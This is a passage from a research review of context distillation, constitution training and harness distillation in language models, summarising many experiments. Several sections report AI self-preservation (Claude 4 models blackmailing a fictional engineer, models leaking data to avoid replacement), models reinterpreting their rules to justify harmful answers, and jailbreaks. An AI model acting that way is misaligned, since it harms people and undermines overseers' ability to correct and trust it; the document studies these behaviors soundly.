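A natural fix is to train the prompted student to match the teacher too, by adding $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{x,c}\,\|\,T_c)$ to the loss. If both terms reached zero, $q_x$ and $q_{x,c}$ would both equal $T_c$ and therefore each other, but training never gets that far. When the teacher spreads its probability over several good answers, the student with the prompt and the student without it can settle on different ones, each fairly close to the teacher but far from the other. When this fix was applied to Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66 percent by step 10, then slowly recovered.

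Wang and colleagues' own method, No-Context Anchoring, compares the two versions of the student directly. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer without the prompt.
2. The prompted teacher scores that answer, which gives the usual distillation loss.
3. The student processes the same answer again, this time with the prompt in front, which gives $q_{x,c}$ at every token.
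4. A penalty measures how far $q_{x,c}$ is from $q_x$, and the update reduces both the distillation loss and the penalty.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}[q_x]\,\|\,q_{x,c})\big].$$

Here $\beta$, usually 0.5, is the weight of the penalty, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop-gradient") means that $q_x$ is fixed in the penalty, so the penalty only pulls the prompted student toward the unprompted one. The method requires one extra pass through the model per step and no extra writing.

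A small penalty also limits how much the prompt can change the probability of any outcome. The average change in the probability of a correct answer is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x\|q_{x,c})]}$. If the student is right with probability 0.8 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and those are the only two outcomes, the divergence is 0.19 and the bound is 0.31, just above the actual change of 0.3. This bound holds for the exact divergence, but training used an approximation based on 256 tokens at each position.

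| Task and student | With prompt, standard training | With prompt, anchored | Harm, standard training | Harm, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 75.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 50.5 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B | 32.8 | 53.6 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 65.4 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B | 86.5 | 70.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

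Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by 7.2 points on average across all 14. Scores without the prompt usually stayed the same or rose slightly. Anchoring also seemed to limit side effects. Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its ability to detect abusive text after standard training on medical questions, but kept more of it with anchoring. Both design choices appear to matter, since reversing the order of the divergence eventually gave lower accuracy than using no penalty, and letting the penalty change $q_x$ as well removed most of the benefit.

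The method fails in the last row. This small student won 73.4 percent of games without the hints and 86.5 percent with them, so the hints still helped. Anchoring uses the unprompted student as the standard, so it lowered the win rate with hints by 16.4 points while raising the rate without them by 1.1. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much the student has already internalized. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the smaller differences would change in a repeat run.

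A student can pass this test by ignoring the prompt, which would make $q_{x,c}$ equal to $q_x$ whether or not the student had learned anything. The prompt may even contain nothing to learn. The "optimized" medical prompt for Qwen3-8B was just "You are a helpful assistant," which is presumably why it made almost no difference to the untrained model. Wang and colleagues compared the internal values of Qwen3-4B as it processed 16 Sokoban boards with and without hints. With anchoring, the values were nearly identical, which is equally consistent with the model absorbing the hints and with it ignoring them.

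One could separate the two by changing a rule in the prompt and seeing whether the student follows the change, but Wang and colleagues brought back only the original text. A developer who revises a prompt after distilling it would want the student to respond to the new version. There is reason to worry that it would not. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not its prompt contains some misleading cue, and *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models trained this way follow cues less without learning which ones they should follow.

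### Damage that appears only with long reasoning

Scores without the prompt can also depend on how long the student is allowed to reason. Thinking models write out long working, often with false starts and corrections, before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them on mathematics problems. Each model's teacher was a copy of the same model with the full worked solution in its context. When tested without solutions on competition problems, with up to 38,912 tokens per answer, all five scored lower than before training, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

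Most of this would not have shown up under a lower token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the distilled models matched or beat the originals because they reached answers faster. Given 32,000 tokens or more, the original models used the extra tokens to find solutions, but the distilled ones largely did not.

Kaur and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher that has the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", so it gives those words a low probability when the student uses them, even in working that ends at the right answer. The student then learns to hesitate less without having the knowledge that made hesitation unnecessary. The trained models did use fewer words of checking and doubt per thousand tokens. A control also points to the solution as the source of the damage. A larger teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 37.2 to 39.2 percent without the solution, but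 lowered it to 35.0 percent with the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer lowered accuracy less than giving it the whole solution.

The claim about hesitation is less certain. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that teachers given the solution discouraged words like "wait" both in a training setup that improved students and in one that made them worse. Weakening the training signal on those words barely changed how often students used them. Students improved when they wrote short, direct answers during training and got worse when they wrote long reasoning, though the length of the answers and the share of each one that the teacher scored changed at the same time. Kaur and colleagues also found that turning off thinking during training prevented the decline.

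These experiments use a different solution for each problem, and a fixed system prompt reveals much less about the answer. A prompt that asks for brevity or confidence could still cause the same damage, and a withdrawal test with a short answer limit would probably make the damage look like an improvement.

### Gains that do not come from the prompt

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, tested how much of a student's improvement depends on what the prompt contains. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a teacher that had solutions to other problems, or incorrect solutions, in its context, and the student still improved substantially. They then replaced the solutions with one generic instruction. Telling the teacher to answer as quickly as possible raised the student's average accuracy by 17.5 points, and telling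 it to commit to a single approach raised it by 16.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for correct solutions.

The two best instructions also made the teacher's output much less varied, and Hao and colleagues suspect that students gain from this narrowing whatever the text contains. Hurrying helped Qwen3-8B here, whereas shorter reasoning hurt it in Kaur and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because Hao and colleagues turned thinking off in their main experiments, so hurrying cut out less searching.

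A more direct control uses a teacher with no extra text at all. Zhang and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking turned on for the teacher and off for the student's practice answers, and measured each student's gain on held-out problems:

| Text given to the teacher | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer only | 2.41 |
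| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete original reasoning | 2.38 |

Most of the improvement did not require a solution. The polished solution added 1.3 points over no text, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of text. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added two points over no text halfway through training, so the content can matter. Papers that claim a student internalized a prompt should report the gain over a control like the no-text one, but most of the gains in Ye and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' tables lack this comparison.

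The control matters less when the model could not plausibly produce the behavior by itself. Hao and colleagues also taught Qwen3-4B invented facts, such as the name of a nonexistent person's coach, so a correct answer could only have come from the teacher's text. Training on the teacher's answers taught facts of every length quickly. On-policy training learned four-token answers first and 32-token answers last, presumably because the student gets useful correction on the end of an answer only once it has started to produce the beginning. On-policy training also barely helped on math problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, although the prompted teacher did much better and training on the teacher's own answers helped substantially. On-policy distillation may therefore work worst for behaviors that the student never shows unprompted, which may also be the easiest to test.

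### Contrary instructions and further training

Other experiments leave the original prompt out and test whether new instructions can remove the behavior. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 personalities, such as sarcastic or caring, by training them to prefer the answers of a teacher model that had been given a written description of the personality. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and trained a classifier to identify the personality from the reply. Models that had the personality only from a system prompt often reverted to ordinary assistant behavior, and trained models did so least. The instruction is a little ambiguous, though, because a model that has become sarcastic by default can answer naturally by staying sarcastic. The test is therefore good evidence that training changed the default,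 but weaker evidence that the new behavior would survive a direct order such as "stop being sarcastic".

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the next one when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only with distillation, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after further training on text in which the model described itself or talked with a copy of itself. Training the student to match a prompted teacher on single replies evidently left it somewhat dependent on earlier turns in the conversation.

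Later fine-tuning on unrelated data can also weaken a trained behavior, but measuring this requires a control. After 125 steps on harmless instruction data, the Gemma models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* lost 19 to 45 percent of the improvement from their earlier training. The original model also became more prone to follow cues after the same fine-tuning. Once that increase was subtracted, the relapse was within noise of zero for every method tested on Gemma.

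Training that rewards the opposite behavior is much harder to withstand. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, partly by context distillation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Before the reinforcement learning, the constitution-trained models answered at most 1.4 percent of such requests harmfully, against 8 percent for the original model. After 60 steps the rates were 60 and 82 percent, and after 120 steps they were roughly equal. A model trained without the constitution's rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay is not evidence that the rule itself had lasted.

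Khursheed and colleagues also put the constitution back into the instructions, but the model's refusals stayed far below their earlier level. In its written reasoning before 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules did not cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34 percent of its harmful answers. The constitution-trained model had apparently kept its rules and learned to read them narrowly, which would explain why supplying the text again added little. The experiment used one model and a deliberately contrived reward, and because the constitution training had three stages, we can't tell from it how durable the context-distilled part was.

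Some of what the constitution taught did last, mostly in areas the new rewards didn't cover, such as an arbitrary preference for certain cheeses. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that trained character may have persisted in some earlier studies because the later training did not reward the opposite behavior. In one of these, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, further reinforcement learning only slightly weakened the effect of training against scheming. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Baines and colleagues in which a small share of conflicting examples erased the trained behavior.

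Testing a model without a prompt can miss behavior that a prompt would bring back. Inoculation prompting shows this, although its goal is the opposite of context distillation's, since the developer wants the behavior to disappear along with its prompt. The developer trains a model on examples of a bad trait while a prompt explicitly asks for it, so that the model associates the trait with the prompt and behaves well otherwise. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used this on models trained to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond coding. The models rarely misbehaved with no system prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back. Prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including one that called the code secure, also brought it back to some degree.

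That last result makes it hard to guess which prompts will matter. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in the model just before it answered. Prompts that produced a state closer to the training prompt's brought back more of the suppressed behavior, and similarity of state predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is a correlation, from two behaviors in two sizes of one model family. If it also holds for distilled prompts, a test that uses only the original prompt or a few paraphrases could miss the prompts that change the student's behavior most.

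## Training on a constitution

A constitution is supposed to govern situations its writers never listed, so a withdrawal test on familiar kinds of questions isn't enough. Suppose a constitution prohibits deceiving people. Training might teach the model a style, so that it talks warmly about honesty. It might teach a rule, so that the model refuses to write a fake invoice like those in its training data. Or it might teach a disposition, so that the model also refuses to falsify a log while working alone on a company's servers. Distinguishing a style from the other two requires situations where the model has to act, and distinguishing a rule from a disposition requires situations unlike the training data.

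### Critique, revision and AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters to avoid harm without any human labels marking harmful answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts with a model trained only to be helpful and a short list of principles:

1. The model answers a request meant to elicit harm, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and recommends an app.
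2. A prompt asks the same model to critique its answer under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The model replies that the advice invades the neighbor's privacy.
3. Another prompt asks for a revision, and the new answer advises against the plan. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each request.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, leaving out the principles and critiques.
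5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate model, which has one principle in its context, estimates which answer is better.
6. Those estimates train a preference model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward high scores.

The first four steps are a form of off-policy context distillation, with the principles as the teacher's prompt. In the last two steps, the principles are in the judge's context instead of the writer's, so the assistant can learn answers that no prompted model wrote. Bai and colleagues had previously started reinforcement learning from models distilled on the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, but dropped that step because it added little to the results of reinforcement learning.

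A model wrote about three quarters of the 182,831 harmful requests. To test the results, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The model fine-tuned only on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After reinforcement learning, the constitution-trained models were less harmful than those trained on human labels at the same level of helpfulness.

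That comparison somewhat favored the new method. Bai and colleagues told the testers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the rival model was trained on human labels collected when the instructions probably rewarded evasion. The test conversations also resembled the training ones, so the result is at most evidence that the model learned a rule. Some of what the models learned was clearly style, since overtrained versions added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

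The wording of the principles seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but did not noticeably change how harmless they were. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made almost no difference in large models. The principles may have worked mainly by prompting the model to use an idea of harm it already had.

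### Teaching a model to recall the policy

Constitutional AI trains the student on good answers and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI also taught the rules themselves to its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, had the model reason and answer, and filtered the results with a second model that was also given the policy. OpenAI removed the policy from the examples that passed and fine-tuned the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model, still given the policy, to help set the reward.

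Because the reasoning in these examples cites the policy, the student learns to write the relevant rules into its own context. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site. The model decodes it, reproduces the policy's rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. The developer no longer supplies the policy in a prompt, but the behavior still depends on text that the model has to produce before it answers.

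*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) provides some independent support for training models to reason about safety. Models trained simply to refuse often fail against unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Sampling many answers from these models and keeping the best made them much safer, so they seem to have had the necessary knowledge without reliably using it.

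OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also found that o1 generalized strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety training, including its ability to reason at length, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

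### Character training from a constitution

Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Their teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model than the student. They later trained the student on 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations that it had generated, which included details of the character that were not in the constitution.

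One test by Maiya and colleagues infers a model's preferred traits from its behavior instead of asking what it values. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's question, and a judge infers which trait it chose. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked the traits each model tended to choose. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same "loving" constitution. Models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to those in their constitutions, although the constitutions described only desired traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the document.

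The evidence for that is a little circular, since the judge was GLM-4.5-Air, the model the students had learned to imitate. The traits are also mostly manners of speaking. The original Llama model and five of its trained versions all decline to say where to buy steroids, in replies that are sarcastic, tender or phrased in metaphors about rivers. The trained models therefore acquired a useful style that carries over to new topics, but we can't infer much from it about how they would act under temptation.

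Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with a deliberately malicious persona. But in their results, Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 percent with both the loving persona and one meant to tell hard truths. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose by more than ten points with both personas.

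### Documents that explain the principles

In a more recent approach, called midtraining, the developer trains the model on synthetic articles, essays or stories about the constitution's principles after pretraining and before fine-tuning it to be an assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were compatible with either value, so the documents determined which one each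 copy learned.

The more serious test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions, % | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
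| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The middle row copies only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-32B, that kind of fine-tuning caught up with training that included the documents when it was given far more examples, up to 80,000, so the documents may reduce the data needed more than they improve the best achievable result. The test is also closer to the training than it looks, because Li and colleagues wrote the principles specifically about self-preservation and guarding one's goals. The email task therefore puts a temptation already covered in the documents into a new setting.

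They also compared three versions of a document with the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that explained the reasons for them, and one that divided them into many subrules. Adding reasons or subrules reduced both harmful actions and cases in which a model reinterpreted its own policies to justify harm, as the model in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment did. For Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with reasons and 12 percent with subrules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 percent to 0 percent with reasons and 2 percent with subrules. The scope of a bare rule is open to argument, and explaining the reason for it seems to rule out some convenient interpretations.

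### How Anthropic and OpenAI use their own documents

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its simple list of principles with a much fuller constitution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the aim as teaching the model how to think as well as what to do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document has a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

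*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its models on a constitution. Anthropic first uses synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then conversations with carefully written answers, and then reinforcement learning in varied settings. It has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The work began because Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra training data and measured how often it took the harmful option in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

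| Extra training data | Harmful actions, % |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| The same, written under an added system prompt that the student never saw | about 3 |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | 19 |

The second and third rows compare a teacher with a prompt to one without. The assistant rejected the harmful option in both sets of examples, and the sets differed in how it explained itself. The added prompt contained instructions to be open about uncertainty, respect established rules, and defer to humans on final decisions, and the answers written with it discussed these topics at greater length. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its context,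 and the rewritten answer was then used for training without the constitution, much as in the revision stage of 2022. Nearly all of the gain depended on that rewrite.

The advice result is probably the best evidence in this literature for something like a disposition, because the training examples showed an assistant advising a person with a dilemma, while the test gave the model tools and a dilemma of its own. The advice-trained model also showed the least misaligned behavior overall in a broader automated audit. Training on cases similar to the test was less useful outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

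In another experiment, training on documents and stories alone lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though none of them were about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model had merely memorized the constitution. They found that models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more training could improve both recall and conduct without one causing the other. In a smaller model, the improvements also persisted through reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded harmless behavior, which the constitution also encourages.

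OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of intended behavior. *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI trains its models to follow these principles, but that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the document is written mainly for people, that it usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what current models do, and that no single method teaches all of it. According to OpenAI, deliberative alignment helps, but a model can still give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

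Much of the Model Spec consists of defaults that a user may override. For example, a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roast, despite the default against abuse. Training has failed if such a default persists despite every contrary instruction, so the persistence tests in the previous section apply mainly to the rules that nobody can override.

OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec with 596 short conversations, each aimed at one of 225 clauses or topics. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses with the Spec in its context. The conversations are everyday and non-adversarial, and the older models score lower partly because OpenAI wrote some clauses after training them.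 OpenAI also doesn't report scores for the same models with the Spec in their prompt, which a withdrawal test would need.

### Whether the compliance is only on the surface

Critics worry that a model could know its rules in detail and apply them when asked without being committed to what the rules protect. *On Deliberative Alignment* makes this objection to OpenAI's method. It accepts the method as a way to teach rules but calls it frightening to rely on the method as the main alignment strategy, because alignment would then mean avoiding technical violations of rules written in English.

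The strongest experimental support comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages under a charter. The charter bases assignments on qualifications and on who has had the fewest runs that year, and does not mention price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the correct crew under the charter also had the lowest price. On new cases where a different crew had the lowest price, the model chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time.

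Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. Charter-following fell to 13 percent. In conversation, though, this model was about as likely as the other to recite the charter, endorse it, and claim to prefer rules to profit, so talking to the two models would not have revealed the change.

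The 2 percent figure makes the documents look weaker than they were. The other 98 percent of the examples fit either motive, so all the examples that could distinguish the two favored profit, and a sensible learner would also move toward profit. It is still troubling that 164 demonstrations outweighed 190 million tokens of description, because a real training run is likely to contain some stray examples that reward the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect, even on cases where both motives agreed. In another model, documents raised charter-following by 34 points with ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 with reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheap crew anyway.

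They also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practiced. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53 percent with the documents and 19 percent without them, while a smaller Gemma model scored 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, adherence to unpracticed rules fell during fine-tuning. Most conditions had a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

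Training on stories about good AIs has also had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which AIs choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on matching scenarios in which AIs misbehave, and a third on neither. After reasoning training, the copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the stories. In chat tests, the two copies trained on stories performed similarly and at least as well as the third. In tests with tools, the three were indistinguishable. If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the benefit probably comes from making the subject more prominent. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic's stories were written to match its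 constitution and came before fine-tuning on conversations.

The advice experiment and some later work at OpenAI support the other side. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvement across dozens of benchmarks, including outside the training domains and under adversarial pressure. Memorizing phrases seems unlikely to produce these gains.

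The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. A dispatcher's charter is arbitrary, and general good character would not tell a model that ties go to the crew that has waited longest, whereas pretraining has already exposed the model to many discussions of why blackmail is wrong. Training on a constitution may work best when it selects among dispositions the model can already express, as it did with the cheese, and worst when it has to install a rule from description alone. Even then, the selected disposition may be tied to a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, and that even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

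## Experiments that remove workflows and control software

A prompt or constitution influences a model only through the text in its context. A harness also makes decisions, such as which instruction comes next, whether a draft answer is good enough and when to end the run. A model that works without a harness has to make those decisions itself.

### Compiling a flowchart into a small model

A common way to build a customer-service agent is to write a flowchart and have an orchestrator program follow it. At each turn, the orchestrator gives the model the instructions for the current step, then uses the conversation to pick the next one. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil et al., 2026) tested whether a small model could follow the procedure without the orchestrator or the flowchart. The tests used two 14-step flowcharts, one for booking travel and one for fixing problems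 with Zoom, and a 55-step flowchart for insurance claims. The insurance flowchart has six decision points and 2,381 possible routes, not counting loops.

The training worked as follows:

1. A program picks a route through the flowchart and a set of details about the customer, such as a budget, a personality or a type of claim.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the conversation one turn at a time, with the instructions for the current step in its context.
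3. The researchers fine-tune a small open model on the finished conversations, without the instructions, and update all of its weights.
4. In use, the small model talks directly to the customer. Its only prompt is a line such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant."

This is off-policy distillation, with the flowchart and its orchestrator as the teacher's scaffold. The travel model trained on 1,912 conversations.

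For the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 200 customers per condition and then graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The travel experiment included a comparison between two versions of the same model, which has 3 billion parameters:

| Criterion | Trained 3B, no orchestrator | Untrained 3B, orchestrator | Claude, whole flowchart in prompt | Claude, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
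| Task success | 4.11 | 3.93 | 4.53 | 4.17 |
| Information accuracy | 4.75 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.21 |
| Consistency | 4.34 | 4.12 | 4.96 | 4.32 |
| Graceful handling | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.96 | 4.62 |
| Naturalness | 4.12 | 3.96 | 5.00 | 4.84 |

The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.2 points on every criterion except information accuracy, where the difference was not statistically significant. Dennis and colleagues meant this comparison to isolate the effect of moving the procedure into the weights. But the trained model had also learned from nearly 2,000 conversations written by a far larger model, which could have improved its manner regardless of what the flowchart contained. The experiment also lacks two of the four scores in a withdrawal test, including the untrained model's score working alone, so we can't tell how much the orchestrator contributed.

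For Zoom support and insurance claims, the researchers switched to an 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 87 to 98 percent of the scores Claude got with the whole flowchart in its prompt. These percentages slightly overstate its performance because the lowest possible grade is 1, so a model that made no progress would still get about 20 percent. Measured from 1 instead of 0, the range is 83 to 98 percent. The 8B experiments did not include the untrained 8B model, with or without an orchestrator.

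Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less on task success. In travel booking, the trained 3B model failed in 5.5 percent of conversations, the untrained 3B model with an orchestrator in 4.5 percent, and Claude with an orchestrator in 24 percent. The 8B model failed less often than the orchestrated Claude on insurance (9 percent against 17 percent) and about as often on Zoom support (11 percent against 9 percent). The researchers attribute Claude's high failure rate in travel booking to routing errors at decision points, which they say a trained model avoids by construction. The trained model has no separate router, but it can still take the wrong branch. The orchestrated 3B model also relied on a program for routing, and it had the lowest failure rate of the three in travel booking.

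The weakest part of this evidence is that a model did the grading. Claude wrote the training conversations, played the customers and graded the results, so it may have favored the style it had taught. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations, the trained models still reached 83 to 99 percent of the scores of Claude with the flowchart in its prompt. But under GPT-4.1's grading, the orchestrated Claude led on task success in all three domains. In insurance it scored 4.64 to the trained model's 4.16, whereas the trained model had been slightly ahead when Claude graded.

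The criteria also do little to measure whether the agent's statements are true. One trained agent received top marks for task success and naturalness after advising a customer to time a trip to Japan around the Gion Festival "in late May/early June", although the festival is in July.

The trained models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Claude with the flowchart in its prompt. Running a small model on rented hardware instead of paying for Claude accounts for a factor of about 65. The remaining factor of two to seven comes from not resending the flowchart at every turn, and it is larger for larger procedures.

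### Low-rank updates to the weights

The same group then tried cheaper training. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, the small add-ons described earlier. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix, and a higher rank means more trainable numbers. The table shows task success on the same 1-to-5 scale, with Claude as the judge:

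| Task and model | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 3B | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 8B | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 8B | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the models with adapters reached some ending in at least 95 percent of conversations, but often by skipping decision points or finishing too early. The proposed explanation is that learning a procedure requires changing the weights in too many directions at once for an adapter. In a comparison of the weights before and after full fine-tuning, even the best possible rank-128 approximation captured only 43 to 51 percent of the change, measured by its squared size.

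That shows one successful solution is spread over many directions, but a different, low-rank solution could still exist. The analysis also doesn't include a task on which LoRA is known to work well, and the weight changes from full fine-tuning might look much the same there. Overfitting is another possible cause of LoRA's deficit. For full fine-tuning, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out conversations. They describe the LoRA models as trained for 20 epochs, although a rank-32 adapter's held-out loss started to rise after the third. If the tested adapters came from the end of training, overfitting could explain some of the deficit, and perhaps also why rank 128 did worse than rank 32 on travel booking.

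The gap between rank 32 and full fine-tuning was also much smaller with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Averaged over the five criteria, it shrank from 1.7 to 0.86 points on travel booking, from 0.90 to 0.22 on Zoom support, and from 2.17 to 0.85 on insurance. Full fine-tuning still scored higher in every comparison, so the direction of the result seems reliable for this kind of task and these models.

### Distilling a harness on the student's own answers

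A student trained on Claude's conversations gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) addressed this by adapting on-policy distillation. In its method, on-policy harness self-distillation, a program builds the teacher's extra context for each question, instead of using a fixed text as in ordinary context distillation.

One harness classifies Chinese criminal cases by charge and chemical reactions by type. Each training step goes as follows:

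1. The student answers the question without help.
2. The harness finds the five most similar cases in a bank of labeled examples, and the student uses them to draft a label.
3. The harness retrieves five more cases with the drafted label and five with other labels.
4. A frozen copy of the original model, with the question, the draft and these ten cases in its context, gives its own probabilities for each token of the answer from step 1. Training moves the student toward them.

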